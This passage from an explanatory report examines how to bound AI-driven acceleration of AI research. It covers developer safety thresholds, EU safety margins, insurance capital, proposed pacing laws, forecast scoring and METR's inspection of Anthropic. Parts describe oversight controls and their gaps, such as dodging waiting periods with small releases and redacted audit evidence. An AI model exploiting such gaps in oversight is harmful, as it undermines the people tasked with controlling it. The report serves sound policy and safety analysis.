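Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, has one trigger for AI that has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team improving AI. It also uses alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. These thresholds apply the margin rule from the worked example, although the company doesn't publish a general formula for the size of the margin.

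In 2025 Anthropic split its trigger into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. By late 2026, the relevant threshold was AI assistance doubling the pace of capability gains. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of its research.

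That changed on 10 November, when Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and the November decision was made on a forecast, before a test failed.

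The company may still have acted late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, and if METR and the company were applying the same threshold, the company made its determination about four months after the crossing. At twice the usual pace, ECI would rise about ten points in that time.

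### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks are acceptable and to add a safety margin when they apply those limits. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

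- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities.
- People may get around the safeguards, or the safeguards may stop working.

OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 result, where two settings tripled a model's score without new training, is an example of the first two. The Code doesn't set a number for the margin, so one developer could argue for five ECI points and another for 20, and regulators would have to judge each justification. Leaving the number open is sensible while the measurements are poor, but regulators need the developer's test interval, response time and assumed speed-up to check its reasoning.

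### What insurers would need to hold

Insurers face the same problem, and the EU's Solvency II rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose one policy produces the Pareto loss from the earlier example every year. The loss exceeded once in 200 years is about $34 million with a tail index of 1.5 and about $360 million with an index of 0.9. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, the insurer in the second case must charge about $36 million a year for the capital alone.

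Pooling normally reduces the capital needed per policy, because bad years for different customers rarely coincide. For ten independent policies with a tail index of 1.5, the capital per policy falls to a little over half. With an index of 0.9, it rises by about 30%, because a single loss can exceed all the others combined, and each added policy is another chance of such a loss.

The losses may not be independent either. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault at one could produce claims from many customers at once. They also think conventional insurance models, which rely on past claims, will lag too far behind AI to remain useful. They suggest pricing policies partly from tests of the AI systems, much as insurers use simulated break-ins to price cyber risk.

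Insurers can cap their losses with a policy limit. If the example policy pays at most $50 million, its expected loss with a tail index of 0.9 is about $5.8 million, and the insurer never needs more than $50 million to cover it. But victims or taxpayers bear any losses above the limit. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens) and government backstops.

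They also warn that insurers could worsen a disaster by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. In their worst case, about $100 billion of direct damage leads to several trillion dollars of lost output. A cap based only on direct damage would therefore be far too low.

### Agreed pacing as an imposed cap

If nobody can find a natural cap, developers and governments can try to create one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems may improve their successors.

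The proposed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports, and may lengthen it. The next table shows the most growth in effective compute that each wait would allow if each round of improvement doubled effective compute and took no time beyond the wait.

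| Waiting period | Most rounds in a year | Largest gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 117 ECI points |
| 60 days | 6 | About 27 ECI points |
| 90 days | 4 | About 18 ECI points |

The 14-day wait would barely limit the worst case, while a 60-day wait would remove most of the forecaster's tail above 30 points. If the work in each round took 60 days, the 14-day wait would slow the cycle by about a fifth and the 60-day wait would halve its speed. Older models could continue the research during the wait, so it would delay a new model's contribution without stopping progress.

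The cap also fails if one round brings more than a doubling, or if a developer avoids the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the last. Waiting periods therefore need to be combined with a limit on how far capability can rise before someone checks the safeguards.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on capability itself, which developers could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

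Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is a serious problem for bounding jumps, because the two largest gains in the ECI record came from reasoning models. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would give regulators the power to block training or deployment.

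Someone also has to choose the permitted pace. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises a plan by the researcher Boaz Barak because it requires a cap on the rate of progress that Barak does not know how to set. Rearranging the margin formula gives a starting point. If existing safeguards can tolerate a gain of 10 points, and testing and responding take four months, progress should not exceed 2.5 points a month, or 30 a year. Faster testing would permit faster progress, which gives developers a reason to invest in testing.

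A company or country can slow down alone only while it has a lead. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers halved their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would last one to two years. Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks before training its next model used a small part of that time. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

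Critics doubt that the cap would hold. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz questions whether audits would have any force, and notes that companies have withheld full employee access from embedded evaluators to protect trade secrets. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would set a legal limit on capability, so regulators would not have to choose a pace. They would still need a margin, though, because they would have to recognise that a model was approaching the limit and stop its developer in time.

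## Checking a stated bound and revising it

Officials who use the forecaster's table to set a margin need to know if the table is wrong, but they will rarely see a jump large enough to test it. She gives a gain above 45 points a 0.5% chance each year, so if she is right, they would wait 200 years on average to see one. They have to judge her tail estimates from events that happen more often.

### Counting misses

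Suppose the forecaster publishes ten 90% intervals for next year, covering quantities such as benchmark scores, chip shipments and developers' revenue. If the intervals are sound, each has a 10% chance of missing, so she should expect one miss. The chance of four or more misses is about 1.3%, so that many would make her method suspect. Each result also has only a 5% chance of landing above the top of a sound interval. The chance of four or more doing so is about 1 in 1,000, so that outcome would be strong evidence that her upper limits are too low.

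Both figures assume that the misses are independent. If one fast year for AI pushes several results out of range, the chance of four or more misses can be as high as 25% even with sound intervals, because four misses in a quarter of all years and none in the rest still average one a year. The participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament made a correlated mistake of this kind. She can reduce the problem by choosing quantities with different causes and by counting misses over several years.

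Counting misses also ignores their size, so a result one point above the interval counts the same as a result 100 points above it. The upper end of a 90% interval is her 95% quantile, so these intervals don't test the far tail. She would need about 1,000 forecasts to expect one result above her 99.9% quantiles.

### Log scores

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Of the two panellists from earlier, Anna gave a 1% chance of a gain above 30 points and Ben gave 20%.

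| What happens in the year | Anna's score (1%) | Ben's score (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| No gain above 30 points | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| A gain above 30 points | −4.61 | −1.61 |

Ben's score loses about 0.21 to Anna's in every quiet year and gains 3.0 on hers when a jump comes, so about 14 quiet years offset his gain from one jump. The gap between their total scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the record's probabilities under the two forecasts. After five quiet years, the record is 2.9 times as likely under Anna's 1% forecast as under Ben's 20%. If a jump came in the sixth year, the full record would be about seven times as likely under Ben's.

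The method is much slower for rarer jumps. If one person forecasts a 0.5% chance per year and another forecasts 0.05%, it takes about 510 years without a jump to offset the log-score advantage that the first person gains from one jump. Log scores can therefore show within a decade or two whether a 20% forecast is too high, but they can't settle a dispute about rare jumps in any useful time.

Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes a forecaster whose stated maximum turns out to be too low. If she rules out gains above 38 points and the gain is 40, she gave zero probability to what happened, so her score is minus infinity. Her average score then stays at minus infinity however well she forecasts in other years.

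### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Because outcomes arrive so slowly, the forecaster has to revise her tail estimate using indirect evidence. She should write down beforehand what evidence would change her estimate and by how much, since afterwards she could explain away almost anything.

For example, she gives a 4% chance to the hypothesis that AI-driven research has doubled the pace of progress, so that a typical year now brings 30 ECI points. She decides to watch for a gain of at least seven points in a quarter, which she thinks has a 50% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Seeing that gain would multiply her odds by five, from 4:96 to 20:96, which is a probability of about 17%.

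The tail probability rises with the probability of the hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, a gain above 30 points has a 50% chance, so a 4% probability for the hypothesis contributes 2% to the tail. That accounts for all of the 2% in her table if nothing else could produce such a gain. After the update, the hypothesis contributes 8.6%.

Her commitment also applies if the evidence does not appear, so a quarter without such a gain should lower her 4% to about 2.3%. If a forecaster plans to raise her estimate after bad news but not to lower it after a quiet quarter, her current estimate is too low.

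Published examples of such commitments are uncommon. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains one. Its writer doubted that Anthropic's models were as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, but would "radically shorten" the forecast if convinced that they were. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that prediction coming true at around 6%. It also describes what would have to happen in the intervening months for the prediction to come true, so readers have something to check before the deadline.

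### METR's inspection of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence on whether people still set the pace of AI research, as many of these forecasts assume. Its staff had examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

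METR based its main estimate on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because the estimate also varies with the method of analysis, as Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*.

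One way a ratio of slopes can mislead is by making a single large step look like a faster pace. If an index gains 15 points a year, jumps an extra eight points once, and then goes back to gaining 15 a year, the first year after the break shows a gain of 23 points, about 1.5 times the old rate. Measured over two years, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and it keeps falling as more years are included. If the pace had really changed, the ratio would hold steady, so next year's scores will help distinguish the two.

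The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the old rate was 15 points a year but a normal rate for a company in its position would have been 19, recent growth of 28.5 points is a speed-up by a factor of only 1.5.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it calls very uncertain, and thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace went from 15 points a year to 30, AI would account for 12 of the extra 15 points. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings are partly compatible, because spending also covers staff, data and experiments, which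 METR's statement about training compute leaves out. But they conflict on how much of the acceleration AI explains.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months. Its view of particular bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data came in, and it is not confident in the result. This matters less for the proposed speed limits than it might appear to, because a developer can run at twice the usual pace without coming near a fivefold or 16-fold cap on research input.

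Outsiders cannot examine that analysis because Anthropic redacted it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information. METR could state its conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on hidden evidence. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, but accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

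Reading the hidden evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. In the translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreement within METR's team.

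There are still good reasons to take the finding seriously. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. According to thezvi, its team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they talked themselves into one. The evidence for a faster pace is fairly strong, but the evidence for its exact size and cause is weak.

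Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research had been too low. METR (2026) objected in May that the company's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. Benzinga reported that in August the company became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete tests were saturating. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later concluded the August report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

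### What the finding does to the forecaster's bound

The forecaster's bound has not failed. It applies to the public ECI record, which was still rising at about its usual 15 points a year when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Even if the whole frontier had moved at 1.9 times that pace, the year's gain would have been 28.5 points, just under the 30 points she counts as a jump. In her table, a gain that large has a chance of nearly 3%.

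Her assumption that human researchers set the pace has weakened, and the trigger she attached to it would not have fired. She had promised to discard her curve if the index gained 12 points in one quarter, but a sustained pace of 28.5 points a year adds only about seven a quarter. Her trigger could catch a sudden leap but not a steady doubling of the pace, which over two years raises capability about as far as two ordinary years plus a sudden 30-point leap. She needs another trigger for slower changes, such as a gain of 22 points in any 12 months, and one for the assumption itself.

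She should also avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Within a month of METR's report, newspapers covered it, forecasters revised their dates because of it, and Anthropic declared that it had met its own acceleration threshold. All of this rests largely on the same internal data. If she treated two such announcements as independent and multiplied her odds by five for each, her 4% would rise to 51% instead of 17%.

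### How forecasters revised their dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published its revisions along the way, so readers can see what drove them. Its members forecast several milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher could take over AI research. A "top-expert-dominating" AI could automate all white-collar work.

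| When | Milestone | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the *AI 2027* model |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | From late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| Later in 2026 | The group's timelines in general | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Eli Lifland's median | From about 2030 to 2027 |

The first row comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the second from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the third from a later post by the group. A large part of the December delay came from the group becoming less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all of the research itself. METR then found this speedup to be high, so the November revision largely reverses an earlier one.

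The November dates appear in a post by thezvi, who quotes the group at length. All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They say METR's report influenced them most. Kokotajlo had reportedly thought there was about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did.

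A 4% event happens once in 25 tries on average, so this one miss doesn't show that his forecasts were unsound. It does count against him relative to a forecaster who had said 20%, who would have given the outcome five times the probability.

Lifland's three-year move may reflect a much smaller change of mind than it suggests. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a milestone arriving by the end of 2027, 10% to 2028 or 2029, and 50% to 2030 or later. The median is about 2030. Moving 11 percentage points from the last period to the first brings the median to 2027. When probability is concentrated around an early date and a late one, modest evidence can move the median from one to the other. Forecasters should therefore publish their probability for a fixed date alongside the median.

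Some of the group's critics share its worries. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and warns that some forecasters now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also complains that many of the revisions correct for forecasters' earlier failure to respond to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been disclosing for months. If he is right, the forecasters were surprised mainly because they had discounted the companies' statements.

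### Was *AI 2027* accurate?

The assessment of progress against the scenario has changed twice in a year. In *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, a January article in The Independent, Kokotajlo described progress as "somewhat slower" than the scenario and gave his own date as around 2030. By November the group judged that, if METR was right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

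On another measure, progress is far behind the scenario, which forecast that by about now AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times what agents achieve on real research tasks. A detailed scenario can be early on one quantity and late on another, so judging its accuracy as a whole hides the comparison that matters for a bound, which is whether the speed of research is outpacing the safeguards that depend on it.

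### Cotra's range and how quickly it failed

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, shows how an upper limit can fail within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate in case recent progress was faster.

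In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative" and that she now expected more than 100 hours by December. If her January range followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it implied about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, so her central guess had moved to near the old 99% quantile in a month.

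She based this on the model having solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, not on the 12-hour figure, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She also doubted any upper limit because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. A one-hour programming task is hard to split, but teams routinely split month-long projects into parts. If AI agents learned to do 80-hour tasks reliably, they might manage much longer projects by dividing them, and the horizon measured in one person's working time could then rise sharply.

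Her forecast may never get a clear score, because METR's tests can't reliably measure horizons as long as the ones she predicted. Checking a bound requires a test that is still reliable at that level. Her other January forecast, a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, is easier to check.

### Naam's objection from workplace data

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that the forecasters are extrapolating the wrong quantity. His evidence is the gap, described earlier, between the task lengths that benchmarks imply and the nine to 16 minutes at which agents inside Google and OpenAI reach 80% success. He also claims that this gap is growing, which matters for revising a bound. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart predicted.

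The forecast depends heavily on whether the gap is constant or growing. If benchmarks overstate real task lengths by a constant factor of 33, real performance trails by about five doublings. At four months per doubling, every forecast date moves back by roughly 20 months. If the factor keeps increasing, no fixed delay corrects the forecast, because real ability is growing more slowly than benchmark performance.

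The two sides measure different things:

| | METR's 1.9 figure | Naam's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google |
| Work | Well-defined tasks that software can check | Whatever researchers ask agents to do |
| Quantity | How fast an index rises, compared with earlier | The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time |
| Main weakness | Messy work may improve more slowly | Unclear requests and faulty tools count as failures unless someone adjusts for them |

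Both could be right, because METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and METR (2026) has warned that a time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work independently.

The 80% standard also favours Naam's conclusion. In October, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeeded half the time was probably around two hours, several times the 16 minutes for 80%. Failures on short tasks lower the 80% figure, and some have little to do with task length. His trend covers only four months at one company, but his data come from the kind of work that would drive an acceleration, whereas the index consists of tests. He also criticises Anthropic for releasing far less workplace data than OpenAI, so no one can repeat his comparison where METR found the speed-up.

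METR's finding is a reason for the forecaster to widen her tail for ECI gains, and Naam's is a reason to widen her tail for success on real research tasks by less.

### Signals to watch

The time between generations of models is the most direct sign of a tightening loop. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, so they were completed one to two months apart. The generation time in Ord's sense may be longer, because training runs can overlap and a model may not have helped to build the next one. Regulators would need to know which models helped to build which, and from what date.

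The further internal models are ahead of released ones, the more progress outsiders miss. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the first of those three models was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A model can therefore be slightly ahead on a general index and much further ahead in the skill that speeds up research. The general gap could also widen. If it grew from 1.5 points to 11.5 in a year when internal models gained 30, released models would gain only 20.

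Measured research speed-up is the hardest signal to interpret because the available numbers come from different questions. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees told METR that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Participants in a METR (2026) survey gave much lower figures, with a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates from the same code figure that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, although others at METR disagree.

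Individual productivity and company progress can rise by different amounts. In Davidson and Houlden's model, researchers who think 12 times as fast speed up software progress only about 3.5-fold. If software supplies half of all progress and hardware continues as before, overall progress rises to about 2.2 times its old pace, close to METR's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, since the employees answered casually and productivity is not the same as thinking speed. A trial that randomized researchers' access to AI would provide much better evidence.

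The forecaster can set a trigger for each signal. The thresholds below are examples, and she would choose her own before the next readings arrive.

| Signal | Latest reading | Reading at which she redraws her curve |
|---|---|---|
| Time between generations | Completions one to two months apart, possibly overlapping | Under one month, with each model helping to build the next |
| Lead of internal over released models | 1.5 AECI points in August | 8 points, about half a year at the old pace |
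| Speed-up of overall progress | About 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | 3 times, sustained for two quarters |

Only developers can supply these readings, and METR's inspection depended on Anthropic's consent. If a company stops reporting, the forecaster should widen her tail, because she can no longer rule out the readings that would have made her revise it.
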